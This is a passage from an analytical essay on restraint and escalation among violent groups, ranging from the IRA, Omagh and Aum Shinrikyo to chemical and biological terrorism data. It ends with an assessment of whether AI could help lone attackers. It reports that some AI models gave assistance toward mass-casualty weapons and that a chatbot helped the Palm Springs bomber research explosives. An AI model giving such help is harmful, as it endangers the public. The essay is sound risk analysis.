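The IRA did not begin giving up its weapons until October 2001, after it had stopped fighting, so disarmament cannot explain why it stopped. Disarmament probably did make a return to war harder.

The IRA's constituency, the people whose support or tolerance it needed, had shaped its violence long before the peace process. The IRA had some formal limits, such as a standing order against military action in the Republic of Ireland. But according to *The Moral Parameters of Violence* (2021), others emerged from an undeclared negotiation with "the community" and often became clear only when an attack crossed them. Even a well-informed analyst would have had trouble listing these informal limits in advance.

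### Omagh

When leaders restrain an organization, members who disagree may leave. IRA dissidents who opposed the peace process formed the Real IRA in 1997. According to Mapping Militants, a database of armed groups, it carried out several smaller bombings in the first half of 1998 that caused no casualties. On August 1 it bombed the town of Banbridge. *Real IRA*, an encyclopedia entry on the group, notes that a warning came too late to prevent more than 30 injuries.

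Two weeks later, on August 15, the Real IRA bombed the centre of Omagh, a market town. The explosion killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins, and injured about 200. The group claimed that the deaths were accidental and that a warning should have cleared the streets. Callers had warned of the bomb but gave the wrong location, and the police unknowingly moved people towards it.

Warnings helped put people in danger at Omagh, although they had spared lives in Manchester. The Real IRA had reason to know that a warning might fail, because its warning at Banbridge a fortnight earlier had come too late. Even if its leaders were telling the truth about their intentions, they had accepted a serious risk of killing shoppers.

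Omagh had a small Catholic majority, so the attack struck people whom Irish republicans claimed to represent. Sinn Féin and the Provisional IRA condemned it, and public anger forced the Real IRA's leader, Michael McKevitt, to move house. The group suspended operations within days. A member of its executive told the Irish magazine Magill, in *Inside The Real IRA*, that the organization deeply regretted the attack. Magill also reported that some of the group's activists wanted to pursue politics alone, while others wanted to keep the option of resuming the campaign.

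Morrison's *Reality Check* (2020) attributes the change in the Real IRA's violence between Omagh and the group's resurgence in 2007 largely to new laws and the response of the security services, with internal brakes also contributing. The Independent's *Omagh Aftermath* contrasts republican groups, which generally wanted to look like disciplined soldiers, with loyalist groups, which often admitted that they meant to kill Catholic civilians. Public outcry is likely to restrain a group only if it comes from people the group wants to impress.

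### Kabardino-Balkaria

In Kabardino-Balkaria, a republic in southern Russia, restraint continued after an insurgency began but later broke down. Youngman (2020), in *Crossing the Rubicon*, compared 73 statements by the movement's leaders with records of violent incidents.

The insurgency grew out of a religious movement with several thousand members in a population of about 850,000. The movement's leaders, Musa Mukozhev and Anzor Astemirov, publicly opposed armed struggle for years. The authorities nevertheless closed mosques and persecuted members, and young people became harder to hold back. In October 2005 the two leaders took part in a major attack on the republic's capital, Nalchik, and much of the movement followed them into rebellion.

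Even then, the violence stayed limited. There were no suicide attacks, and most of the dead were insurgents or members of the security services. Weakness doesn't explain this restraint well, since a smaller insurgency in neighbouring Ingushetia was far more violent and carried out a sustained campaign of suicide attacks.

Youngman identifies four restraints on the group's violence. Members had family and social ties to people on the other side. Leaders argued that only some killing was morally permissible. They also regarded violence as a means to an end, and hoped to win over local people and Circassian nationalists. Finally, members were expected to obey their leader, and both Mukozhev and Astemirov had the religious training and charisma to persuade them.

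Astemirov was killed in March 2010. Under his successor, Asker Dzhappuyev, insurgents attacked more often and chose a wider range of targets. In December they murdered the republic's most senior Muslim cleric and a prominent nationalist historian. Youngman found no evidence that the group had become more capable. Dzhappuyev still claimed to avoid civilian casualties, but he told civilians to keep away from places where the security services gathered, and said that Muslims had "no right to be civilians" during the war. Later leaders often did not explain their attacks. New recruits had joined the insurgency directly and lacked the older members' ties to local society.

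The security services had killed the men best placed to control the violence, but those deaths only partly explain the rise in killings. Astemirov had already become more hostile to local officials in one of his last statements, and Youngman considers the security services' activity at least as important as the group's internal restraints. After Dzhappuyev's death in 2011, the security services initiated most of the violence. Killings fell almost to their earlier level under the last recognized leader, but by then the insurgency was much weaker.

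The case also shows that the typology classifies arguments better than relationships. It can miss social ties that restrain people who never mention them. A leader's authority can support or undermine restraint. After helping to keep members out of the war, it helped to bring many of them into it in 2005.

### What each reason for restraint depends on

Strategic restraint depends most on other people, because a group has to want something that more violence would put at risk, such as a constituency's support, a place in negotiations or the freedom to operate. The Nordic Resistance Movement, a neo-Nazi organization, is an extreme example. Bjørgo and Ravndal argue that its leaders have no moral objection in principle to mass murder in a future race war, but hold back largely because violence would cost them popular support and could get the organization banned. If they gave up on winning support,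 or the authorities banned them anyway, they would have much less reason to hold back.

Moral restraint can survive without supporters, leaders or any prospect of talks, as Noble's decision at the church shows. Its weakness is that people can reinterpret the rules. In interviews with 91 former white supremacists in North America, most said they had seen killing as an inappropriate strategy, on moral or practical grounds. But killing could become acceptable if they saw it as self-defence in a "racial holy war".

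Organizational restraint depends mainly on leaders members will obey and on the group staying together. Loosely organized movements can criticize or shun people who go too far, but they have little power to stop them. A group's self-image and its view of outsiders usually reinforce its moral or strategic reasons for holding back, and tend to weaken along with them.

The cases suggest several warning signs that outsiders can observe, at least in principle.

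| Reason for restraint | What it depends on | Signs that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: keeping support | A constituency that objects to the violence | The group stops justifying attacks to local people, recruits from outside its old networks or loses followers to a more violent rival |
| Strategic: political gains | Hope of negotiations, elections or legal change | Talks stall, moderates lose influence or peaceful activism brings heavy punishment |
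| Strategic: avoiding repression | A belief that holding back will reduce the punishment | The authorities punish restrained and violent members alike |
| Moral | Shared beliefs about who may be harmed and when | Leaders redefine civilians as enemies, or announce that the conditions for violence now exist |
| Organizational | Leaders with authority and a group that stays together | Leaders die or go to prison, factions split off, violations go unpunished or the group invests in more destructive capabilities |

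Several of these signs appearing together should reduce an assessor's confidence that past behaviour will continue. Behaviour can also change quickly, as the December murders came only nine months after Astemirov's death. But assessors cannot convert any of these signs directly into a probability of attack. Repression, for example, can push some members towards violence while leaving the group too weak to carry it out.

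## Has restraint shaped the use of chemical and biological weapons?

Violent groups have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and have seldom killed many people with them. This could be because the groups were restrained, or because the weapons are hard to make and use, which AI might change.

### What the databases record

Besides the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), START maintains a database of CBRN events involving non-state groups and individuals with ideological motives. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including abandoned plots and attempts to obtain materials. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 84% of the 284 involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Every biological attack in the database since 2011 has used a toxin. Toxins are poisons produced by living organisms, and they cannot spread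 from person to person.

The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people through the chemicals or other agents used, and injured at least 5,845. That is about 1.9 deaths per attack, almost the same as the average for all terrorist attacks in the *Global Terrorism Index* for 2025. Binder could confirm deaths from the agent in only 65 attacks, and had too little information about another 28. At least two-thirds of the attacks therefore killed nobody in this way, compared with roughly half of all terrorist attacks. The periods and settings differ, but attackers who chose these weapons do not seem to have killed many more people per attack.

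A few organizations carried out a large share of the attacks. Attacks rose sharply during the campaigns of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. Ethnonationalist groups, which usually claim to represent a constituency, carried out 56 attacks, second only to Islamist groups with 70. Having supporters to protect evidently does not always stop a group from using chemicals.

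Binder also found 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. In 12 of these, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. They were still willing to use violence, so difficulty or convenience probably explains the change better than restraint does. In the other 20, abandonment alone does not show whether the plotters changed their minds about killing or ran into technical trouble.

These counts are biased in both directions. Binder's team relied on public sources, and 21% of the events are in the United States, perhaps because its courts publish more than others do. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years and attributed 22 of them to a single group in 1998. A secret poisoning may also pass for an accident or a natural outbreak and so be missing from every database. On the other hand, START found that older databases were generally too inclusive and that their compilers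 made little effort to check whether events had happened. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, investigated 54 alleged cases of biological terrorism in the twentieth century and could substantiate only 27.

Definitions change the totals too. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* used the GTD and found 390 incidents and 930 deaths between 1970 and 2018. It covers twenty earlier years that Binder leaves out, and the GTD counts everyone who dies in an attack, including people killed by explosions.

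Leaving out ordinary criminals removes some of the deadliest poisoners. In START's companion database of individual perpetrators, 12 people with criminal motives each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. Killing ten or twenty people with poison therefore does not always take rare skill. Difficulty explains the absence of attacks that kill thousands much better than it explains the scarcity of attacks that kill ten. A more likely reason for that scarcity is that guns and bombs kill more reliably at the smaller scale.

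### Five cases compared

| Case | Probable motive | Intended effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | To win a county election | Voters too ill to vote, with nobody suspecting an attack | 751 people ill, 45 in hospital, no deaths, no seats won |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Disputed; perhaps to revive support for a vaccine programme | Fear and public attention, with an unclear willingness to kill | Five deaths, 17 people ill, a clean-up costing hundreds of millions of dollars |
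| Tamil Tigers, Sri Lanka, 1990 | To capture an army camp | Soldiers unable to fight | More than 60 soldiers injured, no known deaths |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–2007 | To fight US forces and the Iraqi government | Deaths and extra fear | Deaths from the explosions, apparently none from the chlorine |
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, 2014–2017 | To win and hold territory | Deaths, injuries and fear among opposing forces | Dozens of attacks, with little success in killing people |

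### The Rajneeshees

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, ran a commune in rural Oregon and wanted to control the surrounding county. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes how the group's leaders realized local residents would heavily outvote them. The leaders decided to make people in the county's largest town too ill to vote, and the group poisoned diners at ten restaurants as a trial run.

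The planners considered more dangerous diseases but chose one from which most healthy people recover. That choice is good evidence of restraint, because they wanted to keep people from voting and did not need to kill them to do it. They also needed secrecy, which a series of deaths would have endangered. Investigators at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and confirmed that the poisoning was deliberate only about a year later.

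Moral objections to killing had little to do with the commune's restraint. The head of its medical operation had already poisoned Rajneesh's doctor, who barely survived, and other members plotted to murder a federal prosecutor. The commune's mayor later told the FBI that, according to one of the plot's leaders, Rajneesh had said it was best not to hurt people but not to worry if a few died. Nobody has proved that Rajneesh said this. But the attackers were clearly prepared to risk killing people, and a pregnant woman and her newborn baby nearly died.

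Difficulty also constrained the group, whose early attempts made too few people ill. Turner and colleagues attribute its later loss of interest to a combination of scrutiny from health officials, the difficulty of repeating the attack, and the failure of a separate scheme to register thousands of homeless people as voters. Restraint best explains why the poisoning was not deadlier, while difficulty and changed circumstances help explain why the group stopped.

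### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on defences against biological weapons, had acted alone. Investigators noted that an anthrax vaccine programme he considered essential was in trouble at the time. According to The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation*, Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could file charges. No court has therefore tested the case against him, and some scientists still doubt it.

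The encyclopedia entry *2001 anthrax attacks* reproduces the first letters, which advised the reader to take penicillin. Later letters named anthrax. Prompt treatment saves lives, so the warnings are some evidence of restraint. But as with bomb warnings, the sender may have wanted only the fear and disruption that a warning causes.

The warnings did not protect people who never saw them, such as the postal workers and the 94-year-old Connecticut widow who died. Whoever sent the letters either did not foresee such deaths or was willing to accept them. The attack was therefore hard to control, even if the sender wanted only a few deaths, or none.

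If the Justice Department is right that Ivins sent the letters, lack of knowledge cannot explain the low death toll, because he was one of the leading researchers in the field and had access to secure laboratories. But one person working in secret might not have been able to do much more. In a September 2026 article for *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, terrorism analyst Peter Bergen points to shooting as an easier way to kill. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the letters did. An expert who mainly wanted to kill many people would have had little reason to choose anthrax letters. This suggests that the sender wanted to cause fear or attract publicity, but it does not show how many deaths the sender would have accepted.

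### The Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. In June 1990, while short of conventional weapons, they used chlorine against soldiers in an army camp they were besieging in the east of the country. Some of the gas drifted back towards their own fighters. The Tigers do not appear to have used chlorine regularly, although the war lasted until 2009. Binder's database includes nine CBRN attacks in Sri Lanka since 1990, but he does not identify the attackers in his summary.

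Restraint could explain why the Tigers did not rely on chlorine. They claimed to represent the Tamils living around the battlefields and depended on money from Tamils abroad. Both groups might have objected to poison gas, and so might foreign governments. But the Tigers were willing to kill civilians by other means, such as the 1996 bombing of the Central Bank in Colombo, which killed about 90 people, so any restraint had more to do with the weapon and its reputation than with the number of deaths.

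Practical reasons explain why the Tigers stopped using chlorine at least as well as worry about their supporters does. Chlorine had endangered their own side, and they had less need of it once they obtained better conventional weapons. Either motive would have led to the same behavior, so we cannot tell them apart without records of what the leaders discussed.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Bergen gives no example of al-Qaeda having a working chemical or biological weapon and choosing not to use it. Before the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and told him that al-Qaeda had material for a nuclear bomb, which was almost certainly untrue. In November 2001, bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent and said he would use them only if the United States used such weapons first. He probably did not have these weapons, so his promise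 not to use them first is weak evidence of restraint. Eighteen months later, a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that approved using such weapons against large numbers of American civilians.

US officials reportedly also learned of a plan for a chemical attack on the New York subway in 2003, which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, called off because he had something better in mind. If the report is accurate, he may have wanted a larger attack or doubted that this one would work. Either way, not every cancelled attack is an example of restraint.

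Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine bombs to try to poison people, but the CIA officer in charge of operations against the bombers told Bergen that the victims were dying from the blasts rather than the chlorine. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* suggests that chlorine appealed to the group as a way to cause "extra terror". That aim falls short of maximizing deaths, but the group was killing large numbers of people by conventional means at the time, so restraint is a poor explanation for why the chlorine wasn't killing people.

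Islamic State is even stronger evidence that difficulty has limited the use of these weapons. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It repeatedly used chlorine against Iraqi and Kurdish forces and produced mustard gas, but its mustard gas was much less concentrated than that used in the First World War. A group holding back would not have put so much effort into a chemical programme.

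Its supporters abroad behaved similarly. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed from Syria, gave up an early plan for a chemical attack and tried to place a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, it returned to chemicals, but the authorities stopped the plot. The cell seems to have chosen whichever weapon looked more likely to work.

Islamic State never had a usable contagious weapon, so its record does not show whether it would have used one. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian plausibly argue that even Islamic State had constituents and would not have wanted large numbers of them to fall ill.

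### What earlier predictions got wrong

Warnings of mass-casualty terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD) were common well before AI. By the late 1990s, according to Carus, many policymakers thought terrorists would eventually kill large numbers of people with biological agents, while others dismissed the danger because no such attack had happened. Carus rejected both views because he found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties this way but had lacked the ability.

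After September 11, fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction became central to US policy. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The George W. Bush administration went to war in Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Saddam Hussein might give such weapons to al-Qaeda. Saddam had no such weapons, and over the next two decades terrorists produced only crude devices that killed few people.

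Bergen traces part of the mistake to the anthrax letters, which carried jihadist slogans and seemed to show that terrorists were already using WMD in the United States. The FBI eventually suspected a government scientist with expertise and laboratory access that al-Qaeda lacked. Officials also treated al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons as a sign that it could soon obtain them. They might have been more sceptical if they had known the history of Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars but killed only 13 people with nerve agent on the Tokyo subway.

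The forecasters were right that some groups wanted to kill thousands of people, and al-Qaeda did so on September 11 without chemical or biological weapons. The forecasters' main error was overestimating the groups' ability to use these weapons, so their failed predictions are better evidence that the weapons were difficult than that the groups were restrained. Terrorists also had little reason to persist with difficult weapons when simpler ones worked. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

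Bergen now worries that AI will make the old scepticism obsolete. In August 2026 Stanford researchers announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of which causes disease. A month earlier, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported that a third of the 27 AI models it had questioned gave "real assistance" towards a mass-casualty attack with WMD. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

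The interviews are the most direct evidence of demand, but they concern conventional weapons. The other two findings are about ability and do not show that more people want to use it. Bergen also finds the current warnings more credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Those leaders know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of what violent groups want, so a forecast based on capability could again be wrong about demand.

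### Does a record of failure still matter?

The strongest objection to relying on this history is that nearly all of it comes from a period when biological weapons were very hard to make. A group that never came close to having one never had to decide whether to use it. If AI removed some of the difficulty, past failures would be weak evidence about whether future attempts would succeed, and the apparent restraint of many groups might turn out to have been inability.

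The record is also too short to rule out a substantial danger, even if nothing had changed. None of the 28 biological attacks in Binder's database caused mass deaths. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of doing so, the probability that all 28 would fail is:

(1 − *p*)²⁸

If each attack had a 5% chance of success, 28 in a row would all fail about 24% of the time. With a 10% chance, they would still all fail about 5% of the time. The record is even less informative than these figures suggest, because many of the attackers were probably not trying to kill large numbers of people. Natural disease also shows that a long quiet period can precede a disaster. According to a Combating Terrorism Center article on biological threats, COVID-19 came a century after the last pandemic that the article counts as catastrophic.

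However, attempts have also been rare. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* (2022), Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek note that only 38 of the more than 200,000 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. People may have tried so rarely because they expected to fail. If so, attempts should become more common as the work gets easier.

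So far, the long-term trend does not support that prediction. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* describes how the ability to read, write and edit genetic code has spread from closed state facilities to private companies. Yet Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. This is some evidence that falling technical barriers do not automatically create more attackers, but it is not conclusive. Better policing may have offset the change, recent plots can take years to become public, and the remaining practical obstacles, which AI might reduce, may have been the ones that mattered most to amateurs.

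### Contagion and control

A group with a constituency has a particular reason to avoid contagious diseases, because it cannot choose who catches them. COVID-19 spread to virtually every country and infected people regardless of their religion or politics. *Going Viral* argues that a group using a similar weapon would run a significant risk of killing its own supporters, and that a state that supplied the weapon could find the disease spreading at home. The paper therefore concludes that the pandemic probably made contagious weapons less attractive to most groups. The main exceptions are the few groups whose goals call for death on a global scale and some Islamist extremists who care less about harming other Muslims.

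The Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* suggests that terrorists may have learned from COVID-19 how much damage a highly transmissible disease can do. That lesson could attract a maximizing adversary but deter a restrained one. *Going Viral* warns analysts against assuming that every attacker would see so much harm as an advantage.

This reason for restraint is much weaker for chemicals and toxins. They do not spread from person to person, so an attacker can roughly choose the victims. That may help explain why ethnonationalist groups have used chemicals fairly often while biological attacks of any kind have been rare, although chemicals are also easier to obtain.

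In 2022 Stephen Hummel and John Burpo, two US Army officers, warned that new technology might also make biological agents more controllable, allowing terrorists to exploit "tunable" viruses whose effects they could adjust to suit particular aims. HSToday's *A New Age of Bioterror* summarizes their argument, which draws on the different effects of COVID-19 variants. Some caused severe harm around the world, while the Omicron variant was less deadly but caused lasting economic and political disruption. If attackers could choose between such effects, a group that had rejected biological weapons as too indiscriminate might reconsider. Greater control could therefore make more groups willing to use a biological weapon, even as it reduced the number of deaths each wanted to cause.

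COVID-19 also shows why such control may be unrealistic. Nobody chose the effects of its variants, which emerged as the virus spread and evolved. How far a disease spreads also depends on people's behaviour, existing immunity and government responses, none of which an attacker can set in advance. A group that managed to limit the deaths might still lose support once people learned that it had deliberately spread a disease.

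But a group could lose its reason for restraint if it wrongly believed that it could control the weapon. The Real IRA claimed it had expected a warning to clear the streets of Omagh, but the bomb killed 29 people. A similar mistake with a contagious agent could cause harm far beyond one town. An AI model could therefore be dangerous if it gave a group false confidence in predictions of the weapon's effects, even if it did not make the weapon easier to control.

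## Which attackers do want mass casualties?

The usual reasons for restraint mean little to some attackers. Apocalyptic cults expect the world to end, a few people believe all life should end, and others hate society and want it to collapse. CSIS considers these attackers a bigger biological weapons threat than most terrorist groups, because many of them want mass casualties and have no constituents to protect.

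Attackers with more familiar ideologies can also want mass casualties. In its threat intelligence report *Iran War’s Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism*, Recorded Future judges Islamic State supporters the most likely of America's homegrown extremists to carry out such attacks. A sympathizer acting alone in an American city lacks the territory and followers that gave Islamic State itself some reason for caution.

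### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, is the clearest case of an organization that wanted to kill on a huge scale. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a world war that his followers would survive. He also taught that killing people could benefit the victims by sending their souls to a better place, a belief that left little room for moral restraint.

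Political hopes also restrained the cult only briefly. Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in 1990, and all lost badly. Members had already murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against Aum, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989. But the cult began serious attempts to make weapons that could kill thousands after the election, when it had less reason to care about public opinion.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and probably more in Russia, including chemists, doctors and engineers. It had its own laboratories and a great deal of money. By 1993, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, the authorities suspected it of abducting former members and opponents, but they lacked strong evidence and had not restricted its activities. That summer the cult released anthrax bacteria from its Tokyo headquarters. Neighbours complained of a foul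 smell, and some reported nausea and vomiting, but investigators later found no cases of anthrax.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a group as rich and determined as Aum could not make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, the task must be much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, emphasizes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, which had enough money and staff to keep trying. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that most writing about Aum concentrates on its chemical attacks or its bizarre beliefs. The failed biological programme is at least as informative about what the cult wanted.

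The first of Aum's two large attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, had a narrow purpose. On June 27, 1994, members attacked a residential neighbourhood in Matsumoto. Olson (1999) explains in *Aum Shinrikyo* that they chose it because three judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult lived there. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured about 660, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*.

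On March 20, 1995, five members attacked rush-hour trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the district that contains Japan's ministries and police headquarters. Asahara expected the police to raid the cult within days, and Japanese courts later found that he had ordered the attack to disrupt the police investigation. The Tokyo police counted 13 deaths and received injury reports from 6,226 people, most of whom had mild injuries. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports that 54 people were severely injured and 980 moderately affected. Published death tolls range from 12 to 14, partly because one survivor died of her injuries in 2020.

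The Tokyo attack only partly fits the maximizing model. Aum used a military nerve agent on crowded trains and clearly accepted that many people might die. Most of them survived because the members had prepared in a hurry, not because Aum held back. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim adds that the members had not worked out how to use the agent effectively. But an attacker who cared only about the death toll would have waited for a better weapon. Aum attacked early to protect itself because it faced the threat of arrest, which leads many other groups to show restraint.

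Analysts who based their threat model only on Asahara's vision of the end of the world would have missed the attack on the judges in Matsumoto. They might also have expected a larger attack several years later, once the cult was ready.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

Since spring 2025, the FBI has used the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large". They try to make society collapse by spreading "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability". Such people seem to have little reason to limit the harm they cause.

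The FBI has a growing number of these cases. In December 2025 it reported more than 350 investigations connected to 764, an online network that exploits children, and to other nihilistic groups, according to the University of Nebraska Omaha (2025). In November 2026 its deputy director, Christopher Raia, told Congress that it had more than 1,474 pending cases, about 85% more than at the start of the year, according to IANS's *US* (2026). That implies nearly 800 cases at the start of 2026, so the two counts probably do not cover the same cases.

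Neither count measures how many people want mass casualties, because both count investigations rather than attacks and the label covers very different people. *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) lists neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers, people who make hoax emergency calls, producers of child sexual abuse material and mass shooters. Members of the 764 network mostly blackmail children into producing sexual images, and most studies conclude that they want sexual gratification or status, or are fascinated by violence. The people who commit these terrible crimes may have no use for a weapon that could kill thousands. The FBI also cautions that some participants in these networks are not nihilistic extremists.

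Some people under the label clearly want to kill. The FBI applied it to a 14-year-old in Oregon who, according to PolitiFact, allegedly planned an explosives attack and mass shooting at a shopping mall. *Beyond the Headlines*, which warns against treating the label as another name for 764, applies it to the teenagers who carried out school shootings in Wisconsin in 2024 and Tennessee in 2025. According to Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025), both admired earlier mass killers and hoped to join their ranks. One killed two people and the other killed one, but these low death tolls don't show that their aims were modest.

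Analysts also disagree about what some of the more violent groups want. Baumgartner describes the followers of No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764, as seeking total annihilation. Clifford thinks the group wants society to collapse so that white supremacists can benefit, and notes that it publicly broke with 764 in 2024. The difference matters for a threat model because people who hope to rule after a collapse, unlike those who want annihilation, have a reason to avoid a disease that could kill their own side.

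### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured four other people and wrecked the building. The clinic was closed that Saturday, and its embryos survived because it stored them elsewhere.

Bartkus supported efilism, the belief that all conscious life should end because it involves suffering. The name comes from "life" spelled backwards. In *Murder of the Universe?*, Pozzoli (2025) traces the idea to small online communities in the late 2000s and knows of no earlier extremist attack in its name. Not all efilists consider themselves violent. Baumgartner adds that efilism differs from strict nihilism because an efilist may regard ending life as a moral duty, while a nihilist rejects objective morality.

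Bartkus's aim of ending all life was extreme, but the bombing itself had a more limited purpose. In an audio recording, he said he wanted "to get people's attention". He chose a fertility clinic as a symbol of having children, tried to livestream the attack and made a website that answered likely questions about his beliefs. The Intercept (2025) quotes a manifesto attributed to him, which argued that death should come sooner and be "preferably peaceful".

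Bartkus chose a closed clinic, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to choose. But he also wanted a very powerful explosion and set it off where it could easily have killed passers-by. The evidence suggests that he wanted publicity and cared little about bystanders, so he fits neither the restrained nor the maximizing model well.

Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives in January, almost four months before the attack, according to records from the application described in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, report that the conversation was mainly about how to make the most powerful blast. Officials did not name the program (CNBC, *FBI says Palm Springs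 bombing suspects used AI chat program*, 2025).

The published evidence does not show whether Bartkus learned anything from the chatbot that he could not easily have found elsewhere. Prosecutors alleged that he also had help from Daniel Park, who shared his beliefs, supplied materials and spent two weeks running experiments with him. Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports Park's death, so no trial will test the case against him. The bombing is good evidence that an attacker with extreme beliefs wanted AI's help, but weak evidence that AI made the attack worse.

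### Do lone actors kill more people than groups?

*America built a fortress after 9/11* (Lachter, 2026) reports that the FBI now regards lone actors radicalized online as the greatest terrorism threat to the United States. That judgement is about the overall threat, not how many people a typical attack kills. Studies of lethality conflict.

In *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2012), Ramón Spaaij examined attacks in 15 countries since 1968 and found that lone attackers killed fewer than one person per attack on average. Brian Phillips's *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2017) compared lone attackers with terrorist organizations in developed countries. Organizations generally killed more people per attack, but lone attackers killed more in the United States. Phillips attributes this to strong counterterrorism, which makes it hard for organizations to prepare large attacks but is less effective against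 individuals who have no accomplices to give them away.

The answer also depends on whom researchers count as a lone actor. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, had help from an accomplice. A study of single individuals would leave him out, but one that included very small cells would not. Suppose 100 lone-actor attacks killed 60 people in total, an average of 0.6 per attack. Adding Oklahoma City would raise the average to:

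(60 + 168) ÷ 101 ≈ 2.3

That one decision would raise the average number of deaths per lone-actor attack from well below the 2025 average for all terrorist attacks, just under two, to above it.

As with groups, lone actors may kill few people on average because they are unable to kill more, rather than because they choose restraint. If this is often because they lack skill, money and helpers, AI might supply some of these.

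### Could AI help the least restrained attackers most?

The main objection to relying on evidence about groups is that AI may be most useful to people acting alone. They may have no leaders, comrades or supporters to object to an attack, but until now they have also lacked the specialists an organization can recruit. AI could do some of those specialists' work, and there may still be no one to object.

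Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes. He fears that AI will give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The argument would hold even if most angry or desperate people were harmless, because a single exception could kill millions.

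Manheim replies that people who want to commit terrorism rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that very few skilled people want to attack. It is much weaker evidence about the unskilled people Amodei is worried about, because nobody knows how many of them would try if they thought they could succeed.

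A better reply is that people acting alone often lack persistence and choose simple methods. CSIS observes that untrained attackers frequently fail because of stress, inexperience or poor planning, and that AI cannot remove these problems. Aum could keep paying people to work on a weapon after several failures, but a lone attacker has to continue without colleagues or a salary. Guns and vehicles require much less patience. An attacker who wants an audience, as Bartkus did, has a reason to choose an attack he can livestream over an outbreak that people might think is natural. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) accordingly assumes that only a tiny fraction of the people able to make a virus would try to in any year.

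Early evidence suggested that novices would struggle even with help. Transformer describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks using a chatbot or the ordinary internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. But the trial used a model from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

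Some lone actors are also very persistent. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, prepared for years, and prosecutors alleged that Park began buying materials more than two years before the Palm Springs bombing. AI might make persistence easier. CSIS warns that a chatbot could act as a mentor over a long period, answering questions, easing doubts and encouraging commitment. AI agents that can work through long tasks on their own might reduce the patience an attacker needs. Someone would still have to do the physical work and avoid getting caught.

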